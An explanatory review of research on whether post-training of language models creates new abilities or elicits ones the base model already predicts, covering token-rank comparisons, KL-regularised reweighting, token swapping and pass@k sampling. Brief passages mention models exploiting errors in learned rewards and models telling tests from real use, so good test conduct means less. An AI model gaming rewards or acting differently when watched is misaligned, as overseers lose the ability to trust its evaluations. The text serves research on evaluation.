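# Telling new competence from what a base model already predicts

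## What it means for earlier training to predict a behaviour

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict text in an enormous collection of existing writing, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions, work through problems or refuse certain requests. This second stage is called post-training, and the finished model usually does much better than the base model on tests of these behaviours.

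Such an improvement may mean that post-training gave the model a competence it lacked, or that it made reliable something the base model could already do occasionally. Researchers have devised several tests to tell the two apart, for skills such as mathematics and for values such as honesty, but they disagree about the results, especially when the post-training used rewards. Most of the tests compare the trained model with what its base model already predicted, so their conclusions depend largely on what "predicted" means.

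### From base model to finished model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the model's next-token distribution. A program generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the answer "Paris." has a probability of 0.45.

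Pre-training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, so that real text gets higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes models training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Most developers do not publish the data. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is an exception. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training. The base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger of the two model sizes) meant to prepare it for long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days, compared with about nine for post-training.

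The Olmo 3 base model was trained on more than ordinary text. In the middle stage, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A finding that the base model can already reason step by step would therefore be true, but it would not show whether the model learned to do so from ordinary text or from purpose-made examples.

Two forms of post-training matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The examples may come from people, from a stronger model, or from a search that kept only the correct attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model produce its own attempts at a problem instead of showing it answers. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final number with the known answer or by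 running the code, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained with SFT, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with RLVR.

### Why the question needs a budget

Literally asking whether the base model could have produced a behaviour doesn't help us tell whether a competence is new. Softmax never outputs exactly zero for a finite score, so a model gives positive probability to every finite text that its generation rules permit, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Those texts include a correct proof of every provable statement, as well as wrong proofs and gibberish.

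A small probability can also make a model look less capable than it is. A 1,000-token answer in which every token had probability 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ as an exact string, yet the model that wrote it might write something equally good on every attempt. The model's chance of success is the total probability of all acceptable answers. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probability of every correct answer to a question, call the sum s, and count the question as accessible when s exceeds a chosen threshold. In n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 1%, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If s is one in a trillion, a million attempts would almost certainly all fail.

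An observer who sees no successes cannot tell whether the probability of success is tiny or zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes this point central to the subject. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 attempts without a success leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, on the true success rate. The sampling settings also matter, because many programs discard the least probable tokens before drawing, which can reduce a rare answer's probability to zero without any change to the weights.

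Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build the budget into the definition. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a stated budget of sampling, search and further optimization. Three terms follow from it:

- Elicitation makes reliable a behaviour that was already within the base model's accessible support. Some authors call it amplification or sharpening.
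- Acquisition brings within reach a behaviour that was outside the accessible support. Li and Liu call it creation, and others call it teaching.
- Composition joins skills the model already has into a procedure it could not carry out before.

Composition falls between elicitation and acquisition, because the base model could already manage the parts but not the whole. Before any post-training starts, Qu measures how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step when given that step alone. High scores on both predict elicitation, while poor scores on both suggest that the model has to acquire something new. If the model performs the steps well but doesn't produce complete solutions, the problem is composition, which researchers can study on artificial tasks whose component skills are known. If it produces complete solutions but fails the separate steps,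 that points to a measurement error, a memorized answer or an unexpected route to the solution.

### Four regimes

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes according to how far they lie from what the base model does.

Common behaviours are those the base model produces under ordinary sampling. They often include following simple instructions, keeping to a format and adopting a tone. Post-training makes these behaviours more consistent, and it matters little whether the training uses examples or rewards.

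Rare behaviours hardly ever appear in a single attempt but do appear across many. Observers most easily mistake these behaviours for newly acquired ones, because scores can jump. Rare behaviours can also confound comparisons between RLVR and SFT. If RLVR beats SFT trained on ordinary human-written answers, the advantage may come from the checker, which picked out rare successes. As a control, Li and Liu propose SFT on the base model's own answers, filtered by the same checker.

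Other behaviours depend on intermediate steps that the base model is unlikely to produce. Suppose a solution needs twelve steps in a row and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. Complete solutions then appear once in a trillion attempts. But a search that could check each step, keep the good ones and continue from there would need about ten tries per step, or 120 in total. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the procedure for generating attempts differs. Li and Liu therefore treat search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment as the ways training overcomes such barriers.

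The base model never produces unsupported behaviours, so there is nothing for a reward to reinforce, and SFT needs examples from elsewhere. Li and Liu describe these behaviours mathematically as having zero probability under the base model, which is in tension with their remark that softmax gives nonzero probability to many sequences. The category makes sense only in their looser wording, as behaviours that a given model cannot reach with a given budget and training process. An example might be a fact that appeared nowhere in the training data and that no one could infer from it.

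Whether a behaviour counts as rare or unsupported depends on how many attempts one can sample from the base model. A solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts is rare for a laboratory, but unsupported for a student with a laptop, who can't run enough attempts to expect to see it. This rules out a simple yes-or-no answer, so a claim that an ability is new has to state the number of attempts.

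### Reward training as reweighting

For one common kind of reinforcement learning, a formula gives the exact relation between the base model and the ideal result. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, q(y|x) for the same probability after training, and R for the reward. Training seeks the q that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀).

The second term is a penalty for leaving the base model behind. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p₀) over the answers that the new model gives; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. Setting the derivative to zero, under the condition that probabilities add up to one, gives log(q/p₀) = R/β plus a constant, and so

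q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(R/β).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

If β = 0.2 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the factor is exp(5), about 148, for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time then has a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 on correct answers and 0.99 on wrong ones, so the new success rate is 1.48/2.47, or 60%. A higher success rate would lower the reward minus the penalty. At 60%, the reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. A model that was always right would have a reward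 of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, leaving 0.08, and the unchanged base model would have a reward of 0.01 and no penalty.

Training has made every correct answer 60 times as probable without adding any new behaviour. If the base model reached the solution by a familiar method 0.9% of the time and by an unusual one 0.1% of the time, the trained model does so 54% and 6% of the time, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

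| Base success rate | After reweighting, β = 0.2 | After reweighting, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| One in a trillion | One in 6.7 billion | One in 45 million |

The table also shows that an ability can be absent from a large sample and still need only reweighting. A run of 8,192 failed attempts cannot rule out a success rate as high as one in 2,700, and reweighting would raise that rate to about 5% at β = 0.2 and 89% at β = 0.1.

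The rate in the one-in-a-trillion row stays negligible at these settings, but a small enough β would lift it above one half. Repeated reweighting would too. ProRL, a long reinforcement-learning recipe that Wu and colleagues examine, periodically resets the reference model, and six full rounds of reweighting at β = 0.2 would raise one in a trillion to 91%. Sampling prevents this in practice, because the formula describes the best possible q, while a real training run learns only from attempts the model makes. Ten million attempts at such a problem would have about one chance in 100,000 of including even one success, and without a success the reward is zero throughout.

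Some recent recipes also depart from the ideal by dropping the penalty entirely. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the ideal result approaches the base model filtered to its correct answers. With no penalty, every model that is always right scores the same, including one that only repeats a single correct answer. *RL's Razor* (2025) is more reassuring. It finds that, under certain regularity conditions, training tends towards the perfect-scoring model nearest to the starting point, because it samples from the current model and reweights those samples. Dymetman is concerned with the usual case, in which a network cannot represent the filtered model exactly. Training may then favour a narrow set of correct answers over a broad set that includes a few wrong ones. Neither result implies that reward alone can reinforce what the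 model never samples.

A larger gap is that the formula treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on easy problems may therefore change what the network does on hard ones where it never earned a reward. The arithmetic above neither predicts this transfer nor rules it out.

Li and Liu extend the formula to SFT by treating the example answers as defining a reward that grows with the ratio of an answer's probability among the examples to its probability under p₀. This works for any examples to which the base model gives nonzero probability, so formally all fine-tuning is reweighting. Calling it reweighting is informative only when the factors are modest enough for the budget. Li and Liu also accept that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, but attribute these cases to the search, interaction or new information that came with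 the reward. It is sensible to ask for a mechanism, but this makes their position hard to refute, since almost any success could be attributed to exploration rather than the reward.

### Contrasts that are easy to confuse

Some apparent gains in skill are changes in format. When Wu and colleagues compared models on puzzles, some starting models wrote a palindrome with spaces between the letters, or gave a factorization as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker expected only the right-hand side. A strict checker would have marked these answers wrong, so the researchers cleaned up the formats before scoring. Without that step, some of what reinforcement learning had taught the models about formatting would have looked like better puzzle-solving.

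Reliability is also different from reach. In the same study, the starting model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt on a hard graph-colouring task, which involves colouring a set of points so that no two connected points match. ProRL answered 96%. Given 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved all of them. Researchers call this second measurement pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gain is enormous for a user who asks once, but it is no evidence of extended reach. The starting model had already trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning added and doesn't cover the original base model.

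A model's statements of a value are easily mistaken for evidence that it holds the value. Pre-training text is full of statements of principle, so a base model can fluently continue "I would never deceive a customer, because". Post-training that makes such sentences frequent has elicited a way of talking. A model that held the value would act on it in situations that do not call up the familiar phrases, including ones where deception would earn a higher score. Rewards do not automatically separate the two, since Korbak and colleagues note that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want and that models can exploit its errors. Good conduct in tests is also weaker evidence than it was, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

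A model may write a proof nobody had written before without having learned to do so in its latest training. Most long texts that a base model generates are new as exact strings, and a new proof may combine known lemmas in a way to which the base model already gave a small but usable probability. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a score shows that a system can do the mathematics, but not how much pre-training, reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering each contributed. Measuring those contributions requires access to earlier versions of the model and a stated compute budget for each.

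### Why the answer matters

The distinction matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power, while having to teach a model the ability from nothing is a higher and more predictable barrier. Before training, a model with a hidden ability and a model with none may both score zero, so they propose measuring how many bits of generalizable information the training had to supply.

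Developers already make decisions under this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and outsiders can do their own post-training. An absent ability is then safer than a latent one, but only as long as nobody can easily supply what is missing. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by stronger models. Such a small number suggests that much of the competence was already there, but does not prove it, because 1,000 well-chosen solutions can also contain a method the model had never used.

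## Ranking a trained model's tokens in the base model's predictions

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the most direct way to compare a trained model with its base model is token by token. Researchers take an answer the trained model wrote and check how high the base model ranks each token in its predictions. The test takes little compute and has supplied much of the evidence that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

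### The procedure

The trained model first answers a question. Researchers then show the base model the question and the opening part of that answer, known as a prefix, and the base model computes its probabilities for the next token. The base model writes nothing itself. The researchers look up the token that the trained model wrote at that point, record its place in the base model's list, add it to the prefix and repeat. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which uses the measure to study reinforcement learning, gives the formula:

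base rank = 1 + the number of tokens that the base model scores higher than the one the trained model wrote.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, classify each position in an answer by its token's base rank. A position is unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

Suppose someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and a trained model replies "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." With invented ranks, and each word or punctuation mark counted as one token, the record might look like this:

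| Trained model's token | Base model's most probable token | Base rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | What | 57 | shifted |
| question | question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | ! | 1 | unshifted |
| The | Canberra | 2 | marginal |
| capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| of | is | 2 | marginal |
| Australia | Australia | 1 | unshifted |
| is | is | 1 | unshifted |
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | unshifted |
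| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Seven of the ten tokens are unshifted, including the one that conveys the knowledge. Two are marginal, and the only shifted token is a pleasantry. But the ranks describe the base model's predictions after the trained model has started the reply. On its own, the base model would probably have begun with "What", as if continuing a list of quiz questions, and might never have given an answer.

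### Style tokens and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 instructions, most of them ordinary requests to a chat assistant and a fifth of them harmful or malicious. They compared Meta's base model Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had post-trained on example answers and then on human preferences. The chat model always wrote its most probable token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs of models. The researchers put the share of shifted tokens, those outside the base model's top three, at 5–7% across all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama-2-7B result.

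The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "However", "Here", the first piece of "Remember", and words that open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts tended to be unshifted. When a user asked about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The differences shrank as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choices had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions.

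Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only about 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment (post-training it to behave as a good assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

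The hypothesis has been hard to settle, partly because it is loosely defined, and supporters and critics could each be right about their own version of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence: that few examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, or that a prompt is enough without any training. Critics thought the hypothesis predicted that scores would level off after a little fine-tuning, and then showed that on many tasks scores keep rising with much more fine-tuning.

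Token counts are limited as evidence because they treat every position alike, even though a single token may decide whether an answer is right. If 7.8% of the tokens in a 250-token answer are shifted, that is about 20 tokens. The change is superficial if those tokens are all greetings and connectives, but it may not be if even one is a digit that determines the result of a calculation.

### Imitating the trained model

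If post-training mainly changes style, a base model that gets the style from a prompt should do about as well as the trained model. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt they called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and consists of a general description of a helpful, honest assistant followed by three example questions and answers. They wrote the answers in the style of a chat assistant, with an engaging opening, numbered points and a summary. In one example, the assistant declines to help the user torture a friend and offers advice instead.

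OpenAI's models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 in its chat version. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their post-trained versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. The largest gain for Llama-2-7B was in safety, from 1.57 to 4.29.

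Answers score higher on these measures when they share the qualities of the example answers, so the scores are better evidence of style than of difficult skills. The open models, including those with URIAL, remained weak at mathematics and coding. In a later test on grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama-2-7B solved 3.7% alone, 4.9% with URIAL and 23.0% after chat training.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether a base model could produce the same answers as its chat version. They argue that it is reasonable to say a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. Their experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and two sets of open-ended questions, some on disputed topics and some asking for advice. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems in both by the number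 in either. A chat model's answers to the same question are far from identical by this measure, so they used the similarity between those answers as the target.

With the best prompts, Llama 2's base model reached 0.33 on the advice questions, against 0.34 for the chat model compared with itself, and 0.31 against 0.36 on the disputed topics. However, those prompts included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, so the base model only had to expand it. The comparison also favours the base model because its score comes from the closest of five attempts, while the chat model's score is an average over pairs. The experiment shows that a base model can write like its chat version when given the content, but it is weaker evidence that the base model would produce the same content without the summary.

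Lake and colleagues also found an explanation for why answers become less varied after chat training, a familiar side effect. One long answer from the chat model tended to cover the useful material in several base model answers and to omit mostly unhelpful material. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Chat training may therefore improve answers by gathering into one reply what the base model spread over several, which requires no new information.

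*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) separated style from substance by training only one part of the network. A language model's layers turn the context so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer turns that list into a score for each token. The researchers froze everything except this output layer in Llama 2's base models and trained it to reproduce the chat versions' next-token probabilities. Any improvement therefore had to come from a different way of turning the numbers the base model already computed into scores. The researchers call the part of alignment captured this way "superficial knowledge".

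| Llama 2 model | Arithmetic problems solved | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered all of the safety gain on these tests, on average 78% of the truthfulness gain, and 58% of the arithmetic gain. Refusing a plainly harmful request seems to require little more than a different choice of words, but separate tests are needed to tell whether a model that refuses holds the corresponding value.

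One of their examples shows what the output layer missed. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new layer set out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. On the chat model's answer, the base model still gave its highest probability to 8 where the chat model wrote 6. A base-rank count would record this as one disagreement among many, and only a marginal one if 6 ranked second or third. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also makes deeper changes to how a model reasons and integrates context.

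### What reinforcement learning changes

Chat training mostly changes stylistic tokens, which is unsurprising because it is largely meant to change how a model writes. RLVR's token-level changes are at least as sparse, even though it rewards only correct answers and produces large gains in mathematics.

The most thorough study is *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other researchers had trained from it by different RLVR methods. One method, SimpleRL, keeps the model relatively close to its starting point. The other, DAPO, drops the KL penalty and loosens the limit on how quickly an improbable token can gain probability. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, with 32 answers sampled for each problem.

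Besides ranks, they measured how far the two models' whole next-token distributions differed at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₀ and q are the two distributions and m is their average, it equals

½ KL(p₀ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The divergence between the base and trained models' token distributions is zero when the distributions agree and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. It was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. Changes were most common at the start of an answer, where a model commits to an approach, with a smaller rise at the end.

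They computed these figures using only each model's most probable tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability, as they did when generating answers. A token whose probability rose from 0.75 to 0.99 would therefore count as unchanged. The complete distributions showed the same sparse pattern, so the result doesn't depend on this choice.

At the positions that changed substantially, the trained model mostly promoted tokens the base model already ranked high. Its first choice matched the base model's about 30% of the time, and was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a base probability below 0.01. Meng and colleagues describe this as selecting among plausible options, but add that the rare promotions of improbable tokens may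 matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, makes more of them.

Other studies broadly agree. In *RAST* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter base model given an RL-trained model's answer predicted 95.22% of its tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure. The base model wrote the answer, and they recorded which token the RL-trained model would have chosen at each point. Across four pairs of models, the two disagreed at about 1–4% of positions, where the trained model's choice had an average rank between 2.14 and 2.39 in the base model's predictions. The paper's text reports no case in which that choice fell outside the base model's top five, but its table shows a small share, from 0.01% to 0.12%.

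Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often shifts token ranks much more than reinforcement learning (RL) does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. The average rank shift was 0.98 after RL and 10.6 after SFT on short solutions. On one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer, compared with 390 in the answer of a model trained on long solutions. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Meng and colleagues likewise found that SFT changed more positions than RL, throughout the answer, and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three.

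These comparisons vary both the training method and the source of the training text, so they don't establish that examples teach and rewards only select. The SFT examples came from other models, while the RL-trained models learned from their own attempts, which by construction consist of tokens the base model was likely to write. Neither comparison includes Li and Liu's control, SFT on the base model's own correct answers, which would separate the two effects. SFT can also leave few shifted tokens. Two of the three chat models in Lin and colleagues' study had only SFT, and their shares of shifted tokens were as low as the third's.

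A larger shift does not mean a greater gain either. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Huan and colleagues' RL model scored 87.8% and the better of their two SFT models scored 85.0%.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed tokens matter, which counting them cannot show, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models during generation. In the forward direction, the base model writes the answer, but the RL-trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models' distributions differ by more than a set threshold. In the reverse direction, the trained model writes the answer and the base model supplies the tokens at the points of disagreement.

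| Training method and test | RL tokens in base model's answers | Accuracy | Base tokens in RL model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 | 12.7% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | about 5% to over 33% | 181 | 32% to under 4.5% |

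The counts are averages per answer and exclude swaps in which both models would have written the same token. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the trained model took over from the base model 75 times per answer and changed the token in 38 cases, just under 4% of all tokens. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain did not depend on just one or two words.

The reverse swaps are harder to interpret. Many of the base model's substitutions were reasonable, and a human reader would often have treated them as interchangeable with the original tokens, yet the answers still went wrong. On AIME 2025, the mixture of SimpleRL and base tokens scored under 4%, lower than either model alone. Removing what training had added therefore cannot explain the whole collapse, and some of the damage seems to come from the switching itself.

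The forward swaps have a different limitation. The trained model guides the answer throughout, choosing each of the 38 tokens based on the text so far. Akgül and colleagues ran a version in which both models always chose their most probable token and the trained model's choice replaced the base model's wherever they disagreed. The mixture matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it had to, because replacing every token that differs reproduces the trained model's own answer. Their control is more informative because it shows that changing the answer at the right places is not enough. Random alternatives from the base model's top 20 did no better than the base model alone.

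Tokens from a better model can also add skill that the base model never had. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, to supply tokens to a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. With about 13% of tokens from the larger model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the post-trained version of the small model. The mixture therefore gained more than the small model had gained from post-training, and the difference must have come from the larger model.

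Shen and colleagues argue that the gain comes from choosing the right positions. Accuracy reached 29.1% when the larger model supplied about 4% of tokens at the points of greatest disagreement, compared with 26.4% when it supplied 25% of tokens at random positions. Placement matters, but even random placement doubled the base model's score, so the source of the tokens matters too.

### Why high ranks do not show that the base model could do the task

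The test's main flaw is that it scores each token on a prefix that the trained model wrote. At every step, the base model is given all the earlier decisions, including the right approach to the problem. Someone who could never have devised a proof can often guess its next line, particularly when most of a line repeats symbols from the one before. High ranks therefore show that the base model can follow a good answer, but not that it can make the series of good choices needed to write one on its own.

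Every token in an answer can rank high in the base model's predictions even when the base model is very unlikely to produce the whole answer. Suppose that an answer contains 38 decisive tokens and that the base model gave each one a probability of 0.3. Each could easily rank first or second, so the test would show almost perfect agreement. But even if the base model is certain of every other token, the probability that it makes all 38 choices is 0.3³⁸, or about 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for any feasible number of attempts to produce that answer.

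As with any exact string, that figure is not the base model's chance of success, since many other paths may also lead to the correct result. Qwen2.5-32B solved about 8% of AIME 2024 attempts without any help, which was possible only because it had other paths to correct answers. On a particular problem, though, the correct answers might all depend on a few improbable decisions. The ranks along one successful path look the same in both cases, but sampling the base model many times, as Yue and colleagues did in 2025, can help distinguish them.

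Tokens with the same rank can also differ widely in probability. A second-ranked token may have a probability of 0.45 if the base model splits its probability between two options, or 0.001 if it puts nearly all of it on another token. A small percentage of improbable tokens is enough to make a long answer almost impossible to sample from the base model. About 5% of DAPO's first choices at strongly changed positions had a base probability below 0.01. If the same share held among the 280 tokens that changed DAPO's AIME 2024 score, 14 of them would together multiply the base model's probability of producing the full sequence by less than 10⁻²⁸.

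Akgül and colleagues scored tokens on prefixes from the base model, so the base model no longer benefits from a start written by the trained model. But the base model's answer may already have gone wrong, and the two models may then agree on how to continue a failed calculation. Their stronger evidence comes from ReasonMaxxer, a training method that uses no text from an RL-trained model. It samples a few hundred answers from the base model, finds the points where that model was most uncertain, and raises the probability of the tokens that led to correct answers. Using only tens of problems, it matched or beat models trained with full RLVR on mathematics tests. This supports the view that much of the gain was selection. But the method can use only problems that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so its success is not evidence about problems that the base model never solves.

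### When a low rank reflects only wording

The opposite mistake is to treat a low rank as evidence of new competence. A trained model may begin with a word that the base model would hardly ever use there, even though the base model could do everything that follows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model. Directly after a mathematics question, the word "Okay" had an average base rank of 542, which makes it a heavily shifted token by the usual definition. With "Okay" inserted at the start of its answer, the base model solved 74.9% of MATH-500, compared with 42% when it generated its own opening. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75%.

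The low rank depended on formatting. After the question, a full stop followed by a blank line ranked second, and after that "Okay" was the most probable token. When its answer began with both, the base model solved 78%. The researchers had found this opening without using the trained model or correct answers. They listed openings the base model was likely to write and picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed with each other most.

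To see what such a result implies, it helps to divide the probability of a whole answer into two factors:

p₀(opening and continuation | question) = p₀(opening | question) × p₀(continuation | question and opening).

Training may raise either factor. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions from the same text. When the base model continued an opening that the trained model had written, its accuracy rose to the trained model's level, so most of the accuracy gain came from starting differently.

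The choice of "Okay" was arbitrary. The word opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples that Olmo 3's developers had included in the middle stage of its training. Wang and colleagues repeated a shorter version of that stage after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. Accuracy after the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The retrained model almost never opened with "Okay" (the probability fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷), but it still solved 38.3% of the problems when the researchers supplied that opening.

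A useful check on any low rank is therefore to give the base model the trained model's opening and let it finish, though it may still fail with that opening. In the pastry problem, Llama 2 with its new output layer began with the chat model's words, "To find the total cost", and still got the sum wrong.

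## Sampling the base model many times

Checking how highly the base model ranks a trained model's tokens shows whether it can follow a good answer, but not whether it could have written one. A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times and count the problems it solves at least once. Much of the dispute about reinforcement learning began with this test, because base models often solved as many problems as their trained versions, and sometimes more.

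### Pass@k and its estimator

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of this value over the benchmark's problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The usual estimate is

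pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The estimate is therefore the share of possible selections that include at least one correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@5 is 77.8%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula instead gives 67.2%. The estimator is unbiased, but this shortcut gives results that are too low on average.

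When k equals n, the only possible selection is the full set of answers, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve can therefore depend on problems the model solved only once. A problem with a true success rate of one in 1,024 has a 63% chance of counting as solved after 1,024 attempts.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems. As k grows, a problem the model solves 2% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves every time, so researchers read a large-k score as a measure of reach, meaning how many problems the model can solve within k samples. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pre-trained model places on high-quality answers. It argues on theoretical grounds that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success in post-training and in methods that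 sample many answers and keep the best. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can be a poor guide to later performance, but training on it also improves coverage. A high pass@k in a base model is therefore a sign that post-training has good answers to reinforce.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If the trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 80% at every k. The trained model is 80 times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher from k = 161 onward.

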